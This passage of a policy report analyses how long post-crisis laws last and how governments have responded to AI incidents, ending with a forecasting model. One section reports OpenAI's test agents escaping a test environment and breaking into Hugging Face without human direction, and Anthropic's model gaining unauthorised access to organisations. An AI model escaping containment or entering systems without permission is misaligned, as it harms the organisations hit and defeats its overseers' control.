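None of these studies isolates laws passed after disasters. Freitas-Groff found that policies that had received more news coverage before the vote were somewhat less persistent, which could mean that post-disaster laws are less durable than average. In smaller samples of congressional legislation, he also found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

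He argues that policies last because people stop thinking about them once the vote is over. The best-known theory of why post-crisis rules decay starts from the same loss of attention. Both can be right, because the outcome may depend on who stops paying attention. A policy that everyone forgets stays as it is, but if only the public forgets, the regulated industry can work to weaken it with little opposition.

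### The regulatory sine curve

*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) sets out this theory for financial crises. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks therefore normally have more influence over financial rules than depositors or investors do. A crash makes the public angry enough to overcome the banks' advantage for a while, and politicians who take up the cause can pass a strong law. Then the anger fades, and regulators hear mainly from the banks. Coffee calls the resulting rise and fall in regulation the "regulatory sine curve".

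The theory predicts the direction of change much better than the timing. By Coffee's own account, the laws that followed the crash of 1929 stayed largely unchanged for about fifty years, whereas Dodd-Frank did so for a few years at most. He argues that the villains of 1929 were easier to identify and that few voters understand systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. He adds that rules to limit this risk make borrowing harder, which almost nobody likes. Extreme risk from AI is similarly abstract, and limits on AI could also deprive people of a product they enjoy.

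### Dodd-Frank since 2018

The weakening of Dodd-Frank began before Congress amended it. Dennis Kelleher told a House committee that the act had left more than 400 rules for agencies to write, which gave the industry hundreds of further chances to delay or dilute it (*Testimony of Dennis M. Kelleher*, 2025). Kelleher runs Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. He cited a study that found 93.6% of the agencies' meetings about the Volcker rule, which bans banks from trading for their own profit, were with industry representatives.

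The Dodd-Frank Act's restrictions on bankers' bonuses never took effect. Many observers thought bonuses had encouraged bankers to take reckless risks before 2008, and Congress told regulators to restrict them. A 2011 draft rule would have let each large bank's board decide which traders the restrictions covered. Regulators never adopted that draft or its 2016 successor, much as the CFTC withdrew its rule on trading algorithms. Coffee considers the failure to restrict bonuses the most important defeat, and it happened under the president who had signed the act.

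In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets for a bank to automatically face the strictest supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018) reports that some observers thought the original rules were an overcorrection, while opponents of the change saw it as a favour to large and profitable banks. Coffee thought $50 billion had been too low but $250 billion might be too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest American lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

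In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed within days. A Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers first, but also the looser rules and less assertive supervision. Kelleher's claim that the rollbacks caused that year's bank failures is probably too strong, because the bank lost money when interest rates rose sharply, and the official stress tests at the time did not focus on that risk.

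The response to the failures did not last either. In July 2023 regulators proposed that banks with over $100 billion in assets hold about 9% more capital, the bank's own money that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. They never adopted the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a replacement published in March 2026 would add only 1.6% for the largest banks, and other changes would more than offset that increase. Together, one final rule and five proposals would cut the main capital requirement by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank.

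By the estimate in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025), the final rule, which eased a limit on the largest banks' borrowing, accounts for less than two percentage points of this at the parent-company level. The Federal Reserve (2026) then completed its changes to the stress tests on 30 September. The board voted 6 to 1 for the changes, and banks' results will now be averaged over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). A week later, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported a plan to again raise the size thresholds for tougher standards.

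Even so, the OCC (2026), one of the three federal bank regulators, expects capital to stay substantially higher under the March proposals than it was before the 2008 crisis. The agency was defending its own plan, but reductions of 6% or 8% would be much smaller than the increases made after 2008.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created to police lenders, has fared worse. Congress had tried to protect it by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. But a 2025 law cut its maximum funding for that year from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* reports that the bureau has also dropped a number of lawsuits and made other enforcement a lower priority.

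Courts have kept the bureau from shrinking further. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90% of the bureau's staff, then about two-thirds, and judges stopped the second plan in June (Reuters 2026, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*). In July a court paused mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September a third judge found the attempt to cut off the bureau's funding unlawful (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The judges could protect the bureau because the statute was still in force, so keeping a law on the books has some value even when an administration is hostile to it.

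### Why Europe retreated less

Coffee observed in 2018 that Europe had been slower than the United States to pass reforms after the crisis, but had not undone them in the same way. His explanation is that one party can control the whole American government, whereas no party or leader controls the European Union. Lobbyists who win over the French president still have to persuade 26 other governments. He also acknowledged that Europe might be at an earlier point on the same curve.

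The EU's cap on bankers' bonuses is a small test of Coffee's explanation. In 2013 the EU limited bonuses to 100% of salary, or 200% if shareholders agreed. Britain applied the cap as a member, left the EU in 2020, and abolished the cap in October 2023, while the EU kept it. The rule lasted longer where more governments had to agree to remove it, as Coffee's explanation predicts.

In 2017, however, the European Commission gave up a plan to separate the largest banks' riskiest trading from their other business, after years of deadlock. The EU has also postponed new rules on trading risk until January 2027, partly because the United States had not adopted its version. When one country weakens or delays its rules, others can follow because they fear their own companies will be at a disadvantage. This is a likely problem for AI rules too.

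### Should crisis laws expire by default?

Some legal scholars think laws passed after a disaster often deserve to be rolled back. Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* summarises their view that legislators who act after a crash write bad laws, which critics call "bubble laws" or "quack corporate governance". Roberta Romano of Yale Law School, who popularised the second phrase, proposes that financial laws passed in a crisis expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them. By then legislators would know more about what caused the crisis and what the law had cost.

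Coffee accepts that rushed laws contain mistakes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, led to expensive audits of small companies' internal controls. Regulators relaxed the audit requirement within a few years, and Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012. He thinks the later phase of the cycle usually removes such flaws quickly, and that the greater danger is that it removes the useful parts too.

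Romano gets some support from Ragusa and Birkhead, who found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly rather than because a rival party passed them. If so, ordinary politics is not a reliable way to remove bad rules. But if rules expired, their supporters would have to win a second vote after public interest had faded, when Coffee expects the industry to be strongest.

Several American security and gun laws have carried expiry dates, with very different results:

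- The USA Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.
- After September 11, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Insurers and property developers wanted the programme to continue, and Congress has renewed it four times.
- The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which followed several mass shootings, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.
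- Federal security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them and the chemical industry wanted them kept, but one senator blocked a quick vote.

In the first three cases the better-organised side won, regardless of the law's merits. The fourth shows that an expiry date can also end a rule that hardly anyone opposes. A duty to review a rule while it stays in force, like the one that led the EPA to regulate fine soot, offers some of the benefits of Romano's proposal without this risk.

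### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. By October the Interior Department had imposed and lifted a pause on deep-water drilling, issued rules on well design, and required companies to run safety management programmes. It also broke up the agency responsible for offshore drilling, which had been collecting money from oil companies while policing their safety.

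Congress passed no comprehensive law on offshore safety. The House approved a bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The new rules therefore relied on the department's existing powers, so a later administration could rewrite them without new legislation.

The department took six years to issue the most detailed rule, which set standards in April 2016 for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency and had failed on the Deepwater Horizon. A year later President Trump ordered a review, and in May 2019 the department revised the rule. It said it left 274 of the 342 provisions (80%) unchanged, but that count treats a minor paperwork requirement the same as a major safety test, so it doesn't measure how much protection remained. Among other changes, the revision relaxed requirements for monitoring wells from shore and let some companies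 test their equipment less often.

The Biden administration tightened parts of the rule again in August 2023, for example by requiring companies to send the regulator data on equipment failures. In 2025, under Trump, the department raised a pressure limit for some deep wells in the Gulf so that companies could produce more oil. That limit was not a response to the 2010 disaster, but raising it shows the department's priorities moving back towards production.

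The drilling rules have tightened and loosened with changes of president, whereas Coffee's theory predicts a steady decline. Most of the 2016 rule outlasted the first attempt to weaken it. The separation of safety regulation from revenue collection also survived both changes of party in the following decade.

### Nuclear regulation in 2025 and 2026

The emergency-planning rules that the NRC wrote after Three Mile Island have applied to large American reactors since 1980. The NRC made the first important exception in 2023, when it allowed small reactors to plan for an area that matches their lower risk. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to make the NRC license reactors more efficiently.

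President Trump went much further in May 2025. One executive order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and no more than 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also required the agency to reconsider the assumption behind its radiation limits that every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Another order moved approval of some test reactors to the Department of Energy, so their developers would not need an NRC licence. By early 2026 the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety requirements for such reactors.

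In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a specific reason. Coffee had proposed protecting financial reforms with a permanent watchdog whose members would choose their own successors and could be removed by a president only for good cause. Trump dismissed Hanson even though federal law gave NRC commissioners similar protection against dismissal.

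Supporters of the changes argue that the old rules suited large reactors and made safer modern designs too expensive to build. That may be true of some rules, and no accident has yet tested the new approach. But the pressure for change came largely from rising demand for electricity, including from AI data centres, and from a wish to build faster than other countries, rather than from new evidence about Three Mile Island. Even a rule that has lasted more than 40 years can be vulnerable when the industry it restrains becomes a national priority, as AI already is.

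### What protects a rule

The American drug laws have lasted much better. Since 1938 Congress has required manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it also works. The government has adjusted both requirements. In 1992, for example, it began letting the FDA approve some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence. But no Congress has come close to abolishing either requirement.

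One reason the drug laws have lasted is that the FDA has supporters. Doctors and patients rely on its judgement, and after Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market, politicians of both parties could see the value of its work. The old offshore drilling agency had no comparable public following. The FDA's support makes it politically risky to attack the drug laws openly, though it did not stop the government from announcing about 3,500 job cuts at the agency in 2025.

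Companies that benefit from a rule can defend it more effectively than the public can. FDA approval reassures buyers and keeps out competitors that cannot afford large trials. Since 1992, drug companies have also paid much of the cost of reviewing their applications, which gives them a reason to want a competent FDA.

Having beneficiaries does not always protect a policy from repeal. Ragusa expected the clean-energy subsidies of 2022 to have a good chance of surviving because companies in many Republican districts received them. Eighteen House Republicans had also asked their leader not to repeal the tax credits hastily. But in July 2025 Congress ended many of those credits early. They were less than three years old, and a united Republican Party wanted the money for tax cuts.

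Rules are also harder to repeal once companies have paid to comply with them. Repealing a double-hull requirement would not refund shipowners who had already bought double-hulled tankers, and it would help competitors who had not. Power companies made this argument in 2018, when they asked the EPA to keep limits on mercury from coal plants because they had already spent more than $18 billion on compliance. Capital requirements lack this protection because banks bear the cost every year and would gain from any reduction.

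In *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration*, Patashnik advises lawmakers to think about durability when designing a policy. For AI, a one-off investment such as stronger security at a data centre would probably be easier to protect than safety tests before every release, since developers would have to pay for the tests and wait for the results each time. The largest developers might still defend such tests if smaller competitors found them harder to pass.

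## What governments have done after AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using programs and websites. Nobody was injured, but the agents had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack without human direction. The breach came closer than any earlier AI incident to the warning shot that forecasters describe.

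Almost five months after the breach, no government appears to have adopted a law, rule or order restricting AI developers in response. The breach drew much attention and prompted some bills, and regulators were considering whether to enforce existing rules. Governments have gone further after chatbot-linked deaths, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and a robotaxi accident. In each case, at least one government took binding action within a year of the harm becoming public.

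### From OpenAI's disclosure to the Senate hearing

The intrusion at Hugging Face was already known when OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, Baba Aissa reported on 22 July in *Rocambolesque* (2026). On 31 July the head of Hugging Face said people should be able to sue AI companies over such intrusions, according to Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026). Independent investigators published a report on 26 August.

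The best-known requests from Congress came on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he wanted internal messages and technical records by 1 October and accused OpenAI of giving the investigators too little information. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models.

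The breach was only one reason for these letters. Two days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hawley cited such warnings in his letter. The sequence fits Kingdon's view that an event usually needs something else alongside it to change policy, and it makes the breach's own effect hard to isolate.

That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The bill would do far more than make companies contain the models they test. Kahn suspected that similarly bold bills lost moderate votes after environmental disasters.

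On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". An injunction would bind only OpenAI, but it could come before any new statute.

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Chris Painter, president of the non-profit evaluator METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Paul Ohm,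 a law professor at Georgetown, said that laws on negligence and defective products might already apply, but that courts would take time to work out how. He urged Congress to consider making companies pay for harm without proof of fault (strict liability) when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI avoue que ses agents IA hors de contrôle sont impliqués*. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that summer. Researchers will calculate very different government response rates depending on whether they treat all this as one episode or count every affected organisation.

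### California's law did not cover the breach

California already had a law, SB 53, on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies.

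*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Under that law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but only in limited circumstances. The law was written to reveal early signs of catastrophe, yet it did not require a report of an escape that hurt nobody. A report would not have informed the public directly either, because the statute, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It instead requires anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

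On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new AI rules, including some from SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed in 2024. One of these was a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous models. The order set the agencies a deadline but placed no new duty on AI developers. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a response to public alarm over the hacks and AI researchers' warnings. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

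The agencies reported on 18 November. Their proposals, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would give California:

- mandatory safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- wider reporting of safety incidents;
- power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
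- power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

On 1 December Newsom promised another executive order for the following week and said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings*, thought Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely to call a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately. On 7 December State Senator Josh Becker and the state attorney general presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would require more transparency and limit some uses of computing power. The legislature begins its main work on 4 January (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

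Newsom also signed two AI safety laws in 2026 that legislators had introduced in early 2025, well before the breach. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Crediting these laws to the breach would be a mistake, like crediting East Palestine with rail rules that were already in progress. The November report still recommended making independent checks mandatory, which suggests that neither law had done so.

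### The European Commission's questions

The European Union already had binding rules too. Its AI Act requires companies that build the most capable models to evaluate and limit the dangers those models pose. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the breach.

OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the European Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said, without naming companies, that the first requests under the new powers had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered, among other things, whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape.

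Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

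Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the breaches, because the Act exempts research and both companies were testing their models. People familiar with the Commission's plans said it could treat the incidents as failures to assess the risks of internal research.

Alabama has also used its consumer-protection law to demand internal documents from OpenAI, according to *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur le piratage d'Hugging Face*. Such demands have legal force but are steps in an inquiry. The first binding response to the breach could be a European fine or an American court order, and neither would need a new law.

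### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His death became widely known in October 2024, when his mother sued the company. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with his family. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death.

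In May 2025, seven months after the first lawsuit, New York passed a law requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not human. It took effect that November. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, followed on 13 October 2025, almost a year after the lawsuit and about 20 months after Setzer's death. Since January 2026, companies there have had to maintain a procedure for users who mention suicide, remind children to take breaks, and try to keep sexual material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue.

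The legislature weakened SB 243 before passing it by removing a ban on features designed to keep users coming back. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed another bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless companies could rule out certain foreseeable harms, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. On 10 September 2026 he signed 13 more bills to protect children from technology, so the response was still growing two years after the first lawsuit.

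In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot about climate change. Belgium passed no comparable chatbot law in the next two years. Starting the count with Setzer's death leaves out this earlier case, so the later deaths do not show that governments reliably respond to the first warning.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

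In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the people were women, but some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 images and estimated from it that Grok had produced about three million such images in 11 days.

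Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Both restored it within about three weeks, after X restricted the feature and promised safeguards. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms. In February the British government brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, which Parliament had approved in June 2025.

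The images gave ministers a reason to put into effect a provision that Parliament had already passed. In 1962 a disaster likewise prompted action on an existing American drug bill, but Congress still had to vote on that bill.

### The Cruise robotaxi accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

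California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. It judged the cars unsafe and also said that Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, a claim the company disputed. It is therefore unclear how the department would have treated the same accident if it had trusted the company.

Federal regulators later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. The largest consequence was a commercial decision, as it was when American utilities cancelled reactors after Three Mile Island. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

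### How far each response has gone

The table counts from when each harm became widely known. The chatbot row starts with the October 2024 lawsuit.

| Incident | Months elapsed by early December 2026 | Furthest outcome | Time taken to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise accident | 38 | Enforcement: permits suspended | 3 weeks |
| Chatbot deaths | 25 | Laws in force in New York and California | 7 and 12 months to enactment |
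| Grok images | 11 | Enforcement: temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | Under 1 month |
| Hugging Face breach | Almost 5 | Bills introduced in California | Almost 5 months |

Three of the four incidents in the table led to binding action, but 75% would be a poor base rate for AI incidents, because all four are famous. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms and near harms, had more than 1,000 entries by 2025, and few of them led to a law. The table also records only the strongest response by any government to each incident, which raises the rate further. A forecaster interested only in Congress would have to rescore the incidents using only its responses.

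It is too early to say that the Hugging Face breach failed to prompt a government response. If the limit is two years, governments have until July 2028. This soon after the thalidomide disaster, no country had passed a law in response, and the Exxon Valdez spill had not yet led to the Oil Pollution Act. The Grok case has already prompted a response if temporary blocks count, but it is still unclear whether it will lead to new legislation.

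### Existing powers and narrow remedies

The two fastest responses used powers that governments already had. California could suspend Cruise's permits because the company needed them to operate. Indonesia and Malaysia could order internet providers to block a website. OpenAI did not need a permit to test its agents, so officials had no permit to suspend after the breach.

But legal power does not fully explain how governments have responded. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. No known harm had preceded the order, so the department apparently acted because of what the models could do.

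The completed responses were mostly narrow. California stopped one company's cars, the blocks on Grok ended once X changed one feature, and the chatbot laws mainly require warnings and crisis procedures. These measures address the harm people saw. None requires developers to prove that a new model is safe before release, which Congress did require of drug makers after the Elixir deaths. California's proposals after the Hugging Face breach are much broader, but the state has not enacted them.

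The kind of harm may partly explain why governments went further after some incidents than others. The deaths and the images had identifiable victims, including children, while the Hugging Face breach hit a company and had no effects that most people could see. Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford, told a 2026 conference that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" (Bracy, *AI risks are here*, 2026). On the same panel, Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute warned that such harm can be hard to prove because children's conversations with chatbots are private. The lawsuits over Setzer and Raine put such conversations on the public record.

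### Concern about China

At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because limits on American companies could help China if it did not adopt similar ones. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. President Trump, who wants faster AI development to compete with China, called the industry's appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

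This argument probably makes a general limit on AI development harder to pass in Washington. It is a weaker objection to rules on how companies contain the models they test, because a company can keep its agents inside a test environment without training less capable ones. Ernst herself supported stronger safeguards alongside continued development.

It is hard to say how much the argument about competition with China has delayed legislation. Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly even though it has little to do with China. The chatbot laws and the action against Cruise came from states, which do not conduct foreign policy, and these measures put little burden on the development of more capable models. California's new bills would burden that development, so their progress in 2027 will be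 a better test of whether fear of falling behind China can stop a state, as well as Congress, from regulating AI.

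## Using the historical record in a model of government response to AI

A forecast of how governments will respond to AI accidents needs five estimates: how often events serious enough to count will happen, how often governments will respond to them with new rules, how long that will take, which direction the rules will go, and how long they will last. The historical record narrows the plausible range for each estimate, but most of the ranges are still wide.

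### A range for each input

| Input | Defensible range | Evidence that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Widely known AI incidents | 0.3 to 2.6 a year | Four in about four years |
| Sudden AI accidents that kill at least ten people | 0 to 0.75 a year | None known outside war in about four years |
| Response rate for one national government within two years | 5% to 50% | A list of famous cases, corrected for forgotten failures |
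| Lag under existing powers | Days to six months | Aircraft groundings, trading pauses, Cruise's permits |
| Lag for a new law to take effect | Ten months to five years or more | Twelve disasters and their laws, plus compliance lags |
| Share of responses that tighten control of the danger | 20% to 70% | Individual cases |
| Yearly chance that a rule is repealed or badly weakened | Under 1% to 12% | State referendums, Dodd-Frank |

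The first row counts the Cruise accident, the chatbot deaths, the Grok images and the Hugging Face breach as four events since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If such events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.3 to 2.6 a year. The four are famous cases rather than a fair sample, and the rate may rise as companies deploy more agents. With no deadly accidents in four years, the rate of those could still be as high as 0.75 a year.

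No study directly measures how often warning signs lead to binding government responses. Such responses followed nine of the 12 warning signs that AI Impacts lists, but the list may omit signs that were forgotten because no response followed. If signs that led to a response were 4.5 times as likely to be listed as those that didn't, the true rate would be 40%. If they were 45 times as likely, it would be 6%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the range of 5% to 50% is partly a judgement. The lower half of the range seems more plausible in general, because the statistical studies mostly found little or no effect on laws. The upper half is more plausible where an agency already has the power to act.

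The low end of the range for direction comes from East Palestine, Sandy Hook and the Equifax breach, where the binding changes did not address the main failure. The high end comes from the famous disasters, where most of the laws did address the danger. Some responses loosen control. The best evidence of this is the study of state gun laws, but it doesn't give a share of such responses that a forecaster could apply to AI.

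How long rules last depends on whether only repeal counts as losing a rule, or serious weakening does too. Just under 80% of the policies that narrowly won state referendums were in force a century later, which implies an average loss of about 0.2% a year. Eight years after passing Dodd-Frank, Congress exempted many banks from parts of it. If that were typical, about 12% of rules would be badly weakened each year.

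### A worked example

Suppose that qualifying events happen at random at a rate of λ a year, and that each leads to a binding response with probability p after a lag of L years. The chance that at least one response takes effect within T years is:

1 − exp(−λ × p × (T − L))

The formula subtracts the lag, L, because an event in the last L years of the period would not produce a rule before the period ends.

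The inputs in this example are invented. With 0.5 events a year and a lag of 18 months between event and response, the chance of a response within three years is about 20% if the probability that an event leads to a response (p) is 0.3, and 49% if p is 0.9. Even if every event led to a response, the chance would be only 53%, because an event must happen in the first 18 months to leave time for a response, and there is a 47% chance that none does.

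The lag matters as much as the response rate. With p at 0.3, cutting the lag from 18 months to six raises the chance from 20% to 31%. Raising p to 0.5 while keeping the lag at 18 months has the same effect.

Not all responses will help or last. Suppose that half of binding responses tighten control of the danger, a fifth loosen it and the rest do neither, and that rules disappear or lose most of their force at a rate of 10% a year.

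| Outcome | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any binding response within three years | 20% | 49% |
| A response that loosens control within three years | 4% | 13% |
| A response that tightens control within three years | 11% | 29% |
| A tightening response still effective at three years | 10% | 27% |
| A tightening response still effective at ten years | 35% | 72% |

Rollback has little effect within three years because the rules are still new. Over ten years, with p at 0.3, it cuts the chance of having an effective rule from 47% to 35%.

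Governments also regulate AI without an accident, as California did with SB 53. If there is a 15% chance of a comparable rule within three years without an accident, and p includes only the extra responses that accidents cause, the 20% in the first row becomes 32%.

### Lags compared with AI progress

The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, slightly faster than the median for the twelve disasters. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. At the time of the report, public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours. If the trend continued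 for 17 months, that length would double nearly five times, growing by a factor of about 26. Models could then complete tasks of about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work, by the time a law that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act had passed.

Task length is not a measure of danger, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on several measures but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The comparison is still a reason not to write the details of one model into a law. A statute that lets an agency revise its thresholds would go out of date more slowly.

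A response under existing powers avoids most of this problem. The first trading pauses were introduced five weeks after the Flash Crash, and in that time the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about a quarter.

### Which past cases resemble an AI accident?

People who expect a weak government response to an AI accident often cite COVID-19, while those who expect a strong one cite Three Mile Island or September 11. The choice of precedent matters because the range for the response rate is so wide.

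The researchers who worry that people will get used to gradual AI harms list seven conditions for an event to be an effective warning. It must be likely, early enough to act on, vivid, sudden and surprising. People must also blame AI for it, and it must turn them against AI development instead of making them want more AI.

They expect a pandemic caused with AI's help to be a weak focusing event for AI regulation, for several reasons. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might show no sign of AI's involvement. A developer's records could show that its model had helped, but only if the developer had kept them and the culprit had not split the work between several accounts and models. Governments might be too busy with the disease to deal with AI, while AI companies continued much as before. AI would probably also help to develop treatments, which would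 give people a reason to want more of it.

An AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services would be easier to trace, since AI companies have already caught people using their models for hacking. But the researchers expect such an attack to increase demand for AI in cyberdefence. If a hostile country were responsible, people would blame that country and pay less attention to the technology.

Their main example of a vivid cyberattack supports only part of this argument. In May 2021 the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline shut it down after criminals attacked the company's computers, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. Less than three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. The response was fast and binding, but it applied to companies that might be attacked. An AI-assisted attack could similarly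 lead to rules for power companies and none for AI developers.

Requiring seven conditions can also make success look less likely than it is. If each had an 80% chance of being met and all were independent, the chance of meeting all seven would be 21%. But several of them overlap, and past governments have acted when some were not met. For example, regulators paused share trading before anyone had settled the cause of the Flash Crash. The researchers want a response that prevents human extinction, though, which is a much higher standard than a binding rule.

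A more hopeful essay argues that AI belongs in a different reference class because it threatens politicians themselves. Politicians could survive most past disasters and legislate afterwards, but an AI catastrophe might kill everyone, including them. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one, and concludes that politicians who understand the danger will act without a disaster to prompt them.

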